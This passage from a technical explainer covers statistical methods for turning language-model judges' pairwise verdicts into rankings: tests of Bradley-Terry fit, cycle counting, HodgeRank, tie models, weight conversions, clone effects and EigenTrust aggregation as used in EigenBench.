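The most direct check compares each pair's observed wins with the fitted number. In the balanced cycle, the fitted number is 15 wins per pair and the observed number is 20. The number of heads in 30 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 2.7, so each pair is off by 1.8 standard deviations, which is not remarkable on its own. The squares of the three deviations add up to 10. The model fits three win rates with two free strengths, so we compare this total with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A judge that followed the model would produce a total this large in only about one in 600 records.

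In general, the number of independent checks is the number of different pairs compared, minus the number of candidates, plus one. A full round robin of eight candidates gives 21 checks. Tang and colleagues' schedule of four pairings among five players gives none, so the fit reproduces every observed win rate exactly, even though it is badly wrong. In the anchor design described in "Collecting the judgements", a new candidate is compared with 20 anchors, which gives 19 checks on its strength.

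The chi-squared test assumes independent comparisons, so repeated verdicts on the same two answers make the residuals look too large even when the model is right. Resampling whole prompts gives a fairer test.

Another useful check is to leave out every comparison of one pair, fit the model to the rest and predict the missing win rate. Leaving out individual comparisons is a weaker test, because the pair's other comparisons still influence the fit. In the example with two kinds of prompt, leaving out A against C gives a prediction of 73.5%, compared with the observed 70%. The difference of 3.5 percentage points is the error we would have made if we had never compared A and C.

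### Counting cycles

If a judge gives one verdict on every pair, we can count the cycles without looking for them. In three candidates that don't form a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. If candidate j beats b_j others and there are n candidates, then

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ b_j(b_j − 1)/2

With eight candidates there are 56 sets of three. If the candidates beat 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, there are no cycles. If the top three each beat 6 others instead, there is one cycle. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the fraction you get by dividing the number of cycles by the largest number possible, which is 20 for eight candidates. A single cycle therefore gives 0.95.

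Even a judge that follows the model produces some cycles (18% in the running example), and a judge that tosses coins produces them in a quarter of all sets of three. To test the model, we should therefore simulate verdicts from the fitted strengths and check whether the real record has more cycles than the simulated records.

Hamilton and colleagues note that multiplying odds is equivalent to a product rule, under which the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is as likely as its reverse. For the judge with the 20-to-10 cycle, independent verdicts would produce one direction eight times as often as the other. If we count cycles only among verdicts on the same prompt, a judge that follows the model on each prompt should produce both directions equally often, even if its strengths change between prompts. So if both directions are equally common but the overall odds don't multiply, the likely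 cause is a mixture of prompts.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted cycles in three small language models' judgements about which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. They prove that under Bradley-Terry, if candidates are equally spaced in log-strength, the share of sets that form cycles falls towards zero as more candidates are added at the end of the scale. The language models' share stayed flat as the number of candidates grew, and the paper presents this as a departure from Bradley-Terry. The result isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry, because the smaller groups were drawn at random from the full set of candidates. On average, a random subset has the same share of cycles as the full set for any judge, including one that follows Bradley-Terry exactly. This also means that a random sample can be used to estimate the cycle rate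 from fewer comparisons.

Among the judges, Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four data sets. Qwen 2.5 7B had the most cycles on three of the four, but it produced the most stable rankings when the procedure was repeated with a new sample of pairs. A low cycle count therefore does not guarantee that a second run will give the same ranking.

### Splitting the log-odds into a ranking and a circle

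Cycle counts ignore how strong each preference is. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a method, now called HodgeRank, that uses this strength. It takes a number for each pair, such as the log-odds, and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to those numbers. These differences are the ranking part of the data, and the remainder is the circular part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total sum of squares of the data.

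With three candidates and equal weight on each pair, the circular part for each pair is a third of the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. This sum is zero if the multiplication rule holds.

| Record | Odds of A over C from the chain | Observed odds | Circular share of the squared log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (20, 20 and 24 wins in 30) | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| A beats C by only 20 to 10 | 4 | 2 | 11% |
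| Two kinds of prompt | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.8% |
| Cycle | 4 | 0.5 | 100% |

With more candidates, the circular part splits further into loops of three and longer loops that can't be built from them. In a full round robin, every longer loop can be built from loops of three, so the second kind appears only when some pairs haven't been compared. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Here the circular part consists mostly of small loops, and we can trust the order of candidates far apart in the ranking but not of neighbours. Jiang and colleagues regard a small circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

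Chance can also produce a circular part, so its size needs to be compared with simulated data, just as a cycle count does. A pair with a record of 30 to 0 has infinite log-odds, so it first needs a pseudo-win or a similar adjustment. The method can still handle large data sets. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) describes a variant that ranked 17,770 films from about 100 million Netflix ratings.

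### How often AI judges break the rule

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models judge answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a test for chatbots. They averaged each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% however far apart the chatbots were in quality, not far below the 25% expected from random choices. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences depended on the order of the answers.

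GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference, so order bias was not the only cause of cycles. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced order bias but increased the number of cycles.

These cycles largely disappeared in the averages, and the win rates among 20 chatbots across all instructions contained none. Some win rates still departed from the multiplication rule. GPT-4-Turbo, as a candidate, won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The rule predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, and the observed rate was 72%. AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so sampling error could explain a gap of that size.

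Violation rates from different studies are hard to compare. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. It treats three candidates as testable only if two of the verdicts already form a chain. If the percentages cover only those cases, a judge choosing at random would have a violation rate of 50%, and the three judges are further from random than judges with the same rates in the AlpacaEval test would be.

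Chawla and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on newer models. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders. The researchers measured how far the win rates fell short of strong transitivity and compared the shortfall with simulations in which each item had a single score, without assuming the logistic curve. The violations were larger than chance in nearly every case and remained significant for every model and task when the wording and order were held fixed. This is also evidence against Thurstone's model and any other model that adds the same kind of independent noise to one score per item.

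In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In other cases the problem was patchy knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes behaved as if Denver were the third-largest American city on the list and sometimes as if it were the 41st.

### Tests on games and votes

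Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight data sets, including chess, tennis, the card game Hearthstone and 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They fitted ratings to half of each data set and added them as extra predictors in a second fit to the other half. If the model is right, the second fit already contains everything useful about the players, so the extra predictors shouldn't improve it. This test found no misfit for Chatbot Arena or Hearthstone until they switched to predictors that can represent cycles. They ultimately rejected the model on all eight data sets.

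They also tested how well several methods predicted each result from the earlier ones. The table gives the average log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

| Data | One rating per player (Elo) | Vector of ratings per player | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

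In tennis, most pairs of players rarely or never meet, so there is too little data to fit a method with many parameters, and the single rating does better even though it is wrong. In Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck, the vectors improve on a 50% guess by more than twice as much as the single rating does.

The Arena result is the most relevant to language models. The vectors didn't help there, even with about 23,000 votes per language model. With 1.5 million votes, a test can detect departures from the Bradley-Terry model that are too small to matter for prediction. But the result comes from votes averaged over many people and prompts, and a single judge with a narrow set of prompts could depart further from the Bradley-Terry model.

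### What a wrong model estimates, and what to use instead

When no set of strengths can reproduce the judge's preferences exactly, the fit still summarises them, but the summary depends on how often each pair is compared. If every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks candidates by average win rate. This order is correct under strong transitivity but may be wrong under weak transitivity alone. For example, a candidate that beats every other candidate 51% of the time should rank first, but it has a lower average than one that narrowly loses to it and easily beats the rest.

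The best remedy depends on why the model fails.

**Splitting by prompt type** works if we know the types. In the earlier example, it recovers strengths of 9, 3 and 1 on one half of the prompts and equal strengths on the other. But each fit has less data, and someone must decide how to weight the types.

**Adding a covariate** is appropriate when a known factor, such as order or length, influences the judgements. For the AlpacaEval judge, correcting for answer length mattered more than cycles did. When Xu and colleagues replaced comparisons against a single baseline with a round robin and a Bradley-Terry fit, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964. Without the length correction, the round robin reached only 0.854.

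**Vectors** can represent a judge's cyclic preferences if each candidate has two vectors, u and v, and the log-odds of j over k are u_j · v_k − u_k · v_j. The vectors in *EigenBench* can't represent cycles, because the model still gives each candidate a single strength for each judge.

Chawla and colleagues prefer **a mixture of orderings**, in which each choice comes from one of up to five sets of strengths or, with some probability, from a coin toss. The mixture predicted left-out pairs as well as or better than a single set in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. But one ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, even though its choices had failed the test for a single scale. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings.

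**Average win rates** need no assumption about chains. In the running example they are 73% for A, 50% for B and 27% for C. We should compute the rate for each pair first and then average with equal weights, so that pairs compared more often don't count more. The average depends on which other candidates are in the group, so adding one that A beats easily and B doesn't will widen the gap between A and B.

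*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) generalises this last approach. The analyst chooses a summary of the preference probabilities, estimates those probabilities for each prompt with any machine-learning method, then applies a correction that keeps the confidence intervals valid. One summary is the average win rate. Another is the Rank Centrality score, which is the share of time someone would spend on each candidate if they kept moving between candidates, more often towards those that win. A third applies the equal-weight least-squares step of HodgeRank to the log-odds on each prompt and averages the results. It agrees with Bradley-Terry if the Bradley-Terry model holds on each prompt.

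The choice of summary changes the numbers even when a judge follows Bradley-Terry exactly, as Judge A does in the running example. Judge A's strengths divided by their total are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, while Frauen and colleagues' version of Rank Centrality gives 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26.

Nonparametric methods also need a schedule that covers more pairs. Frauen and colleagues assume that every pair has some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt. A Bradley-Terry fit uses the multiplication rule to fill in missing pairs, so anyone who drops the rule has to collect those comparisons or replace it with another assumption.

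### When a wrong model is good enough

With enough data, a significance test will reject almost any simple model, so a significant result is a poor reason to abandon this one. Comparing the size of the errors with the differences that matter is more useful. If the fit misses win rates by 2 percentage points and two candidates are 200 Elo points apart, the errors won't change their order. If the candidates are only 10 Elo points apart, the model predicts a win rate of 51.4%, and errors of 2 percentage points could easily reverse their order.

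If only the ranking matters and the schedule compares every pair equally often, the fit is at least as good as average win rates. If the schedule is uneven, an easy test is to refit with equal total weight on every pair. In the example with the cycle, this gives A, B and C equal strengths, which shows that the uneven schedule produced the 100-point lead. If the scores barely change, the uneven schedule did little harm. Predictions are least reliable for pairs that the judge never compared, and a few direct comparisons are the best way to test them.

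*EigenBench* chooses pairs at random, which keeps its schedule roughly even, so each judge's fitted order should be about right unless the judge's preferences seriously violate strong transitivity. The distances between the fitted strengths are less reliable, and they determine how much weight each candidate gets in the judge's row of the trust matrix.

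## Turning strengths into a row of the trust matrix

The scale of each judge's strengths is arbitrary. If judge A's strengths are 4, 2 and 1 and judge B's are 200, 400 and 100, an average of the two sets would follow judge B almost entirely, for no good reason. The usual solution is to divide each strength by that judge's total:

w_j = s_j / Σ s_k

Multiplying all of a judge's strengths by the same factor doesn't change the row, because the factor cancels when each strength is divided by the total. Judge A's strengths of 4, 2 and 1 become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and strengths of 400, 200 and 100 would give the same row. In terms of log-strengths, the formula is e^θ_j / Σ e^θ_k, which machine-learning researchers call the softmax. Applying it to all three judges in the running example gives a complete trust matrix.

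| Judge | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Dividing by the total also guards against manipulation, because when every row sums to 1, each judge has the same amount of trust to hand out. *EigenBench* combines the rows with EigenTrust, which was designed for file-sharing networks. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) points out that without this division, malicious users could give each other arbitrarily high trust values and easily subvert the system.

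### What a weight means

Luce's choice axiom says that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. If it holds, a weight is the chance that the judge would pick that candidate as the best of the whole set. Judge A prefers A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1. If those odds still hold when it sees all three answers at once, its chances of picking A, B and C must be in the ratio 4:2:1 and sum to 1, so they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

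Hamilton and colleagues prove that a judge's choices from every possible subset satisfy the axiom if and only if some set of strengths gives their probabilities through this formula. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where the subset has two members.

But nobody has observed judge A choosing among three answers. We infer the weights from pairs, and other theories of choice fit the same pairs almost equally well. For example, Thurstone's model can predict that A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 80.5% of the time. We couldn't distinguish these rates from judge A's true rates with 90 comparisons. Yet the same model gives A, B and C chances of 0.593, 0.287 and 0.121 of being picked as the best of three, so C's weight is about a sixth lower than under Luce's axiom.

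A discrepancy also arises when a judge's strengths vary across prompts. The earlier judge, whose strengths are 9, 3 and 1 on half the prompts and equal on the other half, would pick A as the best of three on 51% of prompts, but the strengths fitted to its pairwise verdicts give A a weight of 0.49.

These errors are small, but they could be larger for a real judge. We can test this directly by showing the judge all the candidates' answers to each prompt in a sample and counting how often it picks each candidate. With 200 prompts, the standard error on a weight of 0.571 is about 0.035. Landesberg recommends a similar check because a judge that does well on pairs may not do well at picking the best of several answers.

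### Allowing for ties

Chang and colleagues imagine a judge that compares all the answers to a prompt and picks the best. Because *EigenBench* allows ties, the judge chooses at random among answers that tie for first place. They take the probabilities from the Davidson-Luce model, which Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) introduced in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* to extend Davidson's model to larger sets.

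In that model, the chance that a group of candidates shares first place is proportional to the geometric mean of their strengths, multiplied by a tie parameter for groups of that size. With three candidates, the possible outcomes have these relative probabilities:

| Outcome | Relative probability |
|---|---|
| j wins outright | s_j |
| j and k tie for first | λ √(s_j s_k) |
| All three tie | λ₃ ∛(s_A s_B s_C) |

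A geometric mean has the same units as the strengths, so a common factor still cancels. If there is an outright winner, the probability of each item being that winner still follows Luce's formula.

Chang and colleagues leave out ties between three or more candidates. The chance of picking j is then its chance of winning outright plus half the chance of each tie it shares, which gives

w_j = [ s_j + ½λ Σ √(s_j s_k) ] / (the sum of these numerators over all candidates)

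where the sum in the numerator runs over j's rivals. Judge A never declared a tie, so its λ is 0 and the formula gives the same row as before. If it had the same strengths but a λ of 1, the numerator for A would be 4 + ½(√8 + √4) = 6.41. B's would be 4.12 and C's 2.71, and dividing by their total of 13.24 gives weights of 0.484, 0.311 and 0.204. (The appendix of *EigenBench* restates this formula without the square roots, so anyone programming it should use the version in the main text.)

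The row is flatter because ties are shared equally, however unequal the two candidates are. To see how much flatter, let R be the sum of the square roots of all the strengths. The numerator can be rewritten as

(1 − λ/2) s_j + ½λR √s_j

When λ is 2, the first term disappears and the weights are proportional to the square roots of the strengths. When λ is smaller, the weights still approach this proportion as the number of candidates grows, because R grows too. If seven of eight models are equally strong and the eighth is 100 Elo points stronger, the gap between their weights is only 56 Elo points when λ is 1. This probably helps explain why the eight models' kindness scores in *EigenBench* are so close, ranging from 1435 to 1551.

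The extra flattening in large groups comes from a strong assumption. If eight candidates are equally strong and λ is 1, any two compared alone tie a third of the time. But the full group has 28 possible pairs and only eight possible outright winners, so the formula implies that two candidates tie for first 78% of the time. Comparisons between two answers can't test this assumption or estimate λ₃. In the three-candidate example, setting λ₃ to 1 instead of 0 changes the row to 0.465, 0.314 and 0.221.

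The formula also lets irrelevant prompts affect the weights again. With 30 irrelevant prompts added to each pair, as in "Fitting one judge's strengths", a Davidson fit still gives A 0.56 of the total strength. But that fit also gives a λ of about 2.2, which lowers A's weight to 0.45 in the *EigenBench* formula.

This is reasonable if the weight is meant to be the chance of picking A on a random prompt. The judge would have to choose at random on half the prompts, which makes that chance about 0.45. The plain formula is better for measuring how strongly the judge favours A when the criterion applies.

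### Other ways to set the weights

Dividing **average win rates** by their total also gives weights. Judge A's 73%, 50% and 27% become 0.489, 0.333 and 0.178. This works even for a candidate that has never lost. But the win rates of N candidates always add up to N/2, so no weight can exceed 2/N. In a group of eight, even a candidate that wins every comparison gets 0.25.

**A temperature** makes the row flatter or steeper. We divide every log-strength by the temperature before applying the softmax, which is the same as raising each strength to the power 1/temperature. A temperature of 2 gives the square roots again, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the strengths. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight goes to the strongest candidate.

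The same calculation appears in the training of language models on human feedback. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), each answer has a score that corresponds to the log-strength, and training shifts probability towards answers with high scores. According to the survey, when the temperature is low, even a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability, so small errors in the scores become large errors in behaviour. Small errors in the log-strengths likewise become large errors in a row of weights when the temperature is low.

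**The eigenvector of a table of ratios** is the method of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a technique for making decisions that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Someone fills in a table with how many times better or more important each item is than each other item. The method then looks for weights that the table reproduces up to a common factor. If we use judge A's odds as the ratios, the weights 4, 2 and 1 pass this test:

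| | A | B | C | Row multiplied by 4, 2, 1 and summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |

The results are exactly three times the weights we started with, so (4, 2, 1) is an eigenvector of the table and 3 is its eigenvalue. When the ratios multiply perfectly along every chain, the method gives the same row as dividing the strengths by their total, and the eigenvalue equals the number of items. Contradictions make the eigenvalue larger, and Saaty used the excess to measure inconsistency. (This eigenvector comes from one judge's table. The one that combines several judges is a separate calculation.)

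*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses Saaty's method to weight the criteria in a marking scheme. If all criteria count equally, a wrong answer about the capital of France can outscore a correct one by including a heading and a friendly closing. Instead, a language model compares every pair of criteria in both orders and picks the one that matters more for a given prompt. If the two verdicts agree, the more important criterion gets a fixed ratio over the other. Otherwise, the ratio is 1. If the table of ratios is too inconsistent, the model compares all the pairs again, given its earlier judgements and reasons. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent. On six benchmarks, the resulting weights predicted preferences between answers better than equal weights did.

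The fixed ratio is a limitation because the model's judgements show only which criterion matters more, not how much more. Suppose the ratio is 2 and the model ranks three criteria in a clear order. The first is then worth twice the second, and the second twice the third. This implies that the first is worth four times the third, but the fixed ratio makes it worth only twice as much. The eigenvector gives compromise weights of 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196. These keep the order, but the distances between them depend mainly on the ratio the researchers chose. Repeated comparisons, as in the running example, make it possible to estimate the odds from the data instead of choosing a ratio.

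| Conversion of judge A's results | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength divided by total | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Eigenvector of the odds | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| *EigenBench* formula with λ = 1 | 0.484 | 0.311 | 0.204 |
| Average win rate divided by total | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.453 | 0.320 | 0.227 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |

All of these methods give the same order, so anyone who needs only a ranking can skip the conversion. Dividing by the total suits cases where ties are rare and the row should show how often the judge would pick each candidate. The *EigenBench* formula serves the same purpose when ties are common. Average win rates are safer when the Bradley-Terry model fits badly or a candidate is undefeated. Saaty's method suits judges who state ratios directly, and it is more useful for weighting a handful of criteria than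 for ranking models. A temperature is appropriate when the steepness depends on a practical decision, such as how much of a company's traffic to send to its best model. That decision can't be made from the comparisons alone, so whoever makes it should publish the temperature with the results.

### Adding a copy of a candidate

Suppose someone enters an exact copy of assistant A. Judge A has no preference between A and the copy, and its other preferences stay the same, so the strengths are 4, 4, 2 and 1. Dividing by the new total of 11 gives A and the copy 0.364 each. Their combined score is 0.727, compared with 0.571 for A before the copy entered, and B's score falls from 0.286 to 0.182 although no preference has changed.

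The other conversions have the same problem:

| Conversion | B before | B after | Both copies of A together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength divided by total | 0.286 | 0.182 | 0.727 |
| *EigenBench* formula with λ = 1 | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.645 |
| Average win rate divided by total | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.656 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.320 | 0.220 | 0.624 |

This is harmless if only the ratios between candidates matter. With the plain formula, A still has twice the weight of B, and dropping the copy and rescaling restores the original row. Chang and colleagues rescaled scores this way when they tested whether adding new models would change the existing scores. They added Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku to a group of four models, then rescaled the original four scores to sum to 1. The largest change was Grok 4 falling 23 Elo points. The new models also served as judges, so some of that change may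 come from their judgements.

Copies do matter when the weights act as shares of something, such as votes or traffic. A company could then gain influence, even unintentionally, by entering several versions of the same model. The largest *EigenBench* run, for example, included four versions of Claude Sonnet among its 37 models.

If the judge doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a copy can change the strengths too. For the judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 to 10, all three strengths are equal. After we add a copy of A, C has two opponents that it usually beats and B has two that it usually loses to. The fitted strengths become 1.18 for C, 1 for both A and its copy, and 0.85 for B.

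In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a near-copy can substantially change the usual regularised fit. In their example, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but adding near-copies to the data put art on top. The example was designed to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested several ranking methods by adding eight near-copies to a group of eight simulated agents, and ranking errors generally increased.

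Merging exact copies into one candidate solves the problem, but near-copies are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues weight each candidate by how much it differs from the others, then weight each comparison in the fit by the product of its two candidates' weights. In the running example, A and its copy would each count as half an opponent. B's average win rate, which the copy lowered from 50% to 44%, would then return to 50%. The method requires a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can change the weights.

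Plain average win rates aren't enough, as B's fall to 44% shows. Adding copies doesn't change the win rates for individual pairs, so a table of those is the safest summary if nobody needs a single weight per candidate.

### The red bus and the blue bus

So far, we have assumed that judge A would pick one of the two copies 73% of the time. The best-known objection to Luce's axiom is that the judge wouldn't. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 with an example of two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers changed the example to buses.

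Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose a red bus or a train, and the bus company adds a blue bus. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, each pair is still an even choice. Luce's axiom then implies that each option gets a third of the trips. But a commuter who first decides between bus and train will still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the train over the red bus, once even, are now 2 to 1. As Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer point out, no set of strengths can generate choices like these.

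Like near-copies, decoys can break the axiom. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes that people's choices shift when someone adds an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested language models on six axioms of rational choice, and this axiom was the weakest across all the models.

The most relevant evidence on judging answers comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four language-model judges saw the answers two or three at a time. The study compared two kinds of three-answer menu. Both included answers from a model and an unrelated outsider, but the third answer came either from a sibling of the first model (another version or size) or from an unrelated model about as strong as the sibling.

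Adding the sibling to the options raised the odds of the outsider over the first model by about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 17%. In the bus example, the odds doubled. These judges do show the effect, but it is much weaker than in that example, perhaps because two versions of a model differ more than two buses do.

The effect was even smaller within single prompts, where its average over the four judges could be zero. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that siblings tend to do well on the same prompts, which can produce the effect in pooled results even if a judge follows the axiom on each prompt. The pooled effect is the one that matters for a trust matrix, because each row also pools many prompts.

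Similarity also affects ordinary comparisons. In 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decided comparisons, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. In general, the log-odds between two versions of a model were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley-Terry model predicted. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Related models also tied more often. This is probably because related models share most of their quirks, so the few remaining differences decide the vote.

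Economists handle similar options with the nested logit model, in which a chooser first picks a group and then a member of it. In the running example, if judge A treated two siblings of strength 4 as the Arena factors imply, it would choose one or the other roughly 69% to 71% of the time. Luce's axiom gives 73%, and merging the siblings into one candidate gives 57%. The estimate is uncertain because a nested logit fitted to pairs predicted choices among three answers worse than Luce's axiom did for three of the four judges. Still, it suggests that merging sibling models would overcorrect, and that merging is best kept for exact or nearly exact copies.

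### Flat rows and extreme rows

Judge C gives every candidate a third of the weight, but we can't tell why from the row. The judge may be choosing at random because it can't follow the criterion, it may understand the criterion and find the three assistants equally good, or it may have firm preferences that depend on the prompt and cancel out overall.

Forced choices make the first two cases harder to separate. When Yagubyan asked two small judges to mark answers separately, the average marks differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When they had to pick a winner, the same judges often made unstable choices on questions where the marks were almost equal. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem with groups of people. If each person makes only one comparison, a population with no preference looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

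Repeating the same comparisons would help distinguish a judge whose preferences depend on the prompt from one that is guessing, because only the first should give the same verdict each time. Allowing ties also helps, because an indifferent judge can then declare one. But when the strengths are equal, the *EigenBench* formula gives a flat row for any value of λ, so this information is lost unless the researcher also reports λ.

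A partly flat row is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the judge has clear preferences but often declares a tie, or always names a winner but chooses less consistently. For example, a judge with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and a λ of 2 has the row 0.453, 0.320 and 0.227, and so does a judge that never ties but is half as sharp.

At the other extreme, a very sharp judge can put nearly all its weight on one candidate. If there were only two candidates, one twice as strong as the other on the shared scale, the row for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, the sharpest judge that Xu and colleagues found, would be 0.92 and 0.08. The row for the distilled DeepSeek model, the bluntest, would be 0.51 and 0.49. The two judges agree about which candidate is better, and their rows differ only because of sharpness.

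Undefeated candidates produce the most extreme rows, and how extreme depends on the regularisation. In the earlier example, where A won all 60 of its comparisons, dividing the average win rates by their total gives weights of 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111 without regularisation. However, these weights can't show how far ahead A might be.

### Best of a good group or best of a bad one

If three assistants are all kind and another three are all cruel, a judge's comparisons could still give both groups strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the two rows would be identical. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in EigenTrust. If a user gives two others the same trust value, both may be very reputable or both may be mediocre. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) warns that people may read a high value as "very trustworthy" when it only means more trustworthy than the others.

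In a file-sharing network, users count their good and bad downloads, so information about absolute quality exists before the rows are normalised, and someone could keep the counts and check them. Pairwise comparisons don't provide this information, because the strengths are only ratios. It has to come from outside the comparisons, for example from absolute marks on a sample of answers. Another option is to include an anchor of known quality, such as a set of answers that people have already checked and found barely acceptable. Each candidate's odds against that anchor show whether the judge considers it better than barely acceptable, which its share of the row can't show.

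## Combining the rows into one score

A trust matrix holds one set of weights per judge, but a ranking needs a single weight per candidate. The simplest method is to average the rows, which counts every judge equally. *EigenBench* instead uses EigenTrust, which counts each judge's row in proportion to that judge's own score.

In the previous section's trust matrix, judges A and B mirror each other and judge C has no preference, so assistants A and B tie under both methods. To show how the methods differ, we now change the strengths for two of the judges. Judge A keeps its strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for assistants A, B and C, while judge B now has 1, 2 and 1, and judge C has 2, 2 and 1.

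| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Judge B | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Judge C | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Plain average | 0.407 | 0.395 | 0.198 |
| EigenTrust | 0.412 | 0.392 | 0.196 |

### How EigenTrust works

Write T_ij for the weight that judge i gives candidate j, and t_j for the consensus score of j. EigenTrust looks for scores that satisfy

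t_j = Σ t_i T_ij

where the sum runs over judges. In matrix form this is t = tT, and mathematicians call such a t a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. The definition looks circular, because we need the scores to weight the judges and the judges to compute the scores. The solution is to start with equal weights, compute the weighted average of the rows, use the result as the new weights and repeat until the scores stop changing. The first round gives the plain average. In the example, the second gives 0.411, 0.393 and 0.196, which is already within 0.002 of the final answer. If every weight in the matrix is positive, as it is whenever the strengths are finite, there is exactly one solution and the procedure always reaches it.

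Chang and colleagues also describe the scores as the result of having a rotating judge. One model judges all the models' answers to a prompt and picks the best, and the model that wrote it judges the next prompt. A model's score is the share of prompts it judges in the long run. The exact scores in the example are 21/51, 20/51 and 10/51, so A would judge on average 21 of every 51 prompts, B 20 and C 10.

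Weighting the judges changes the scores little here because judge C's row is close to the average of the other two. This holds even though judge A's row counts twice as much as judge C's. The weights in *EigenBench* are fairly even. In the main kindness experiment, the top model's row counts 1.95 times as much as the bottom model's, and for deep ecology the ratio is 2.8. A plain average would probably have given similar scores in both cases.

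The kind of average can matter as much as the weights. If we average the judges' log-strengths instead of their rows, the combined strengths are 2, 2 and 1, and assistants A and B tie. A leads narrowly in the table because judge A has the steepest row, so its preference for itself moves the average further than judge B's equally strong preference for B.

### Leaving out self-trust

Judge A gives more than half of its weight to itself. To see how much this matters, we can set every judge's weight on itself to zero and rescale each row to sum to 1.

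| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | – | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Judge B | 0.500 | – | 0.500 |
| Judge C | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
| EigenTrust | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0.296 |

B now overtakes A because judges B and C each divide their trust equally between the other two, while judge A favours B over C. A's lead therefore depended on its opinion of itself, which may be self-preference or may be correct (see "Collecting the judgements").

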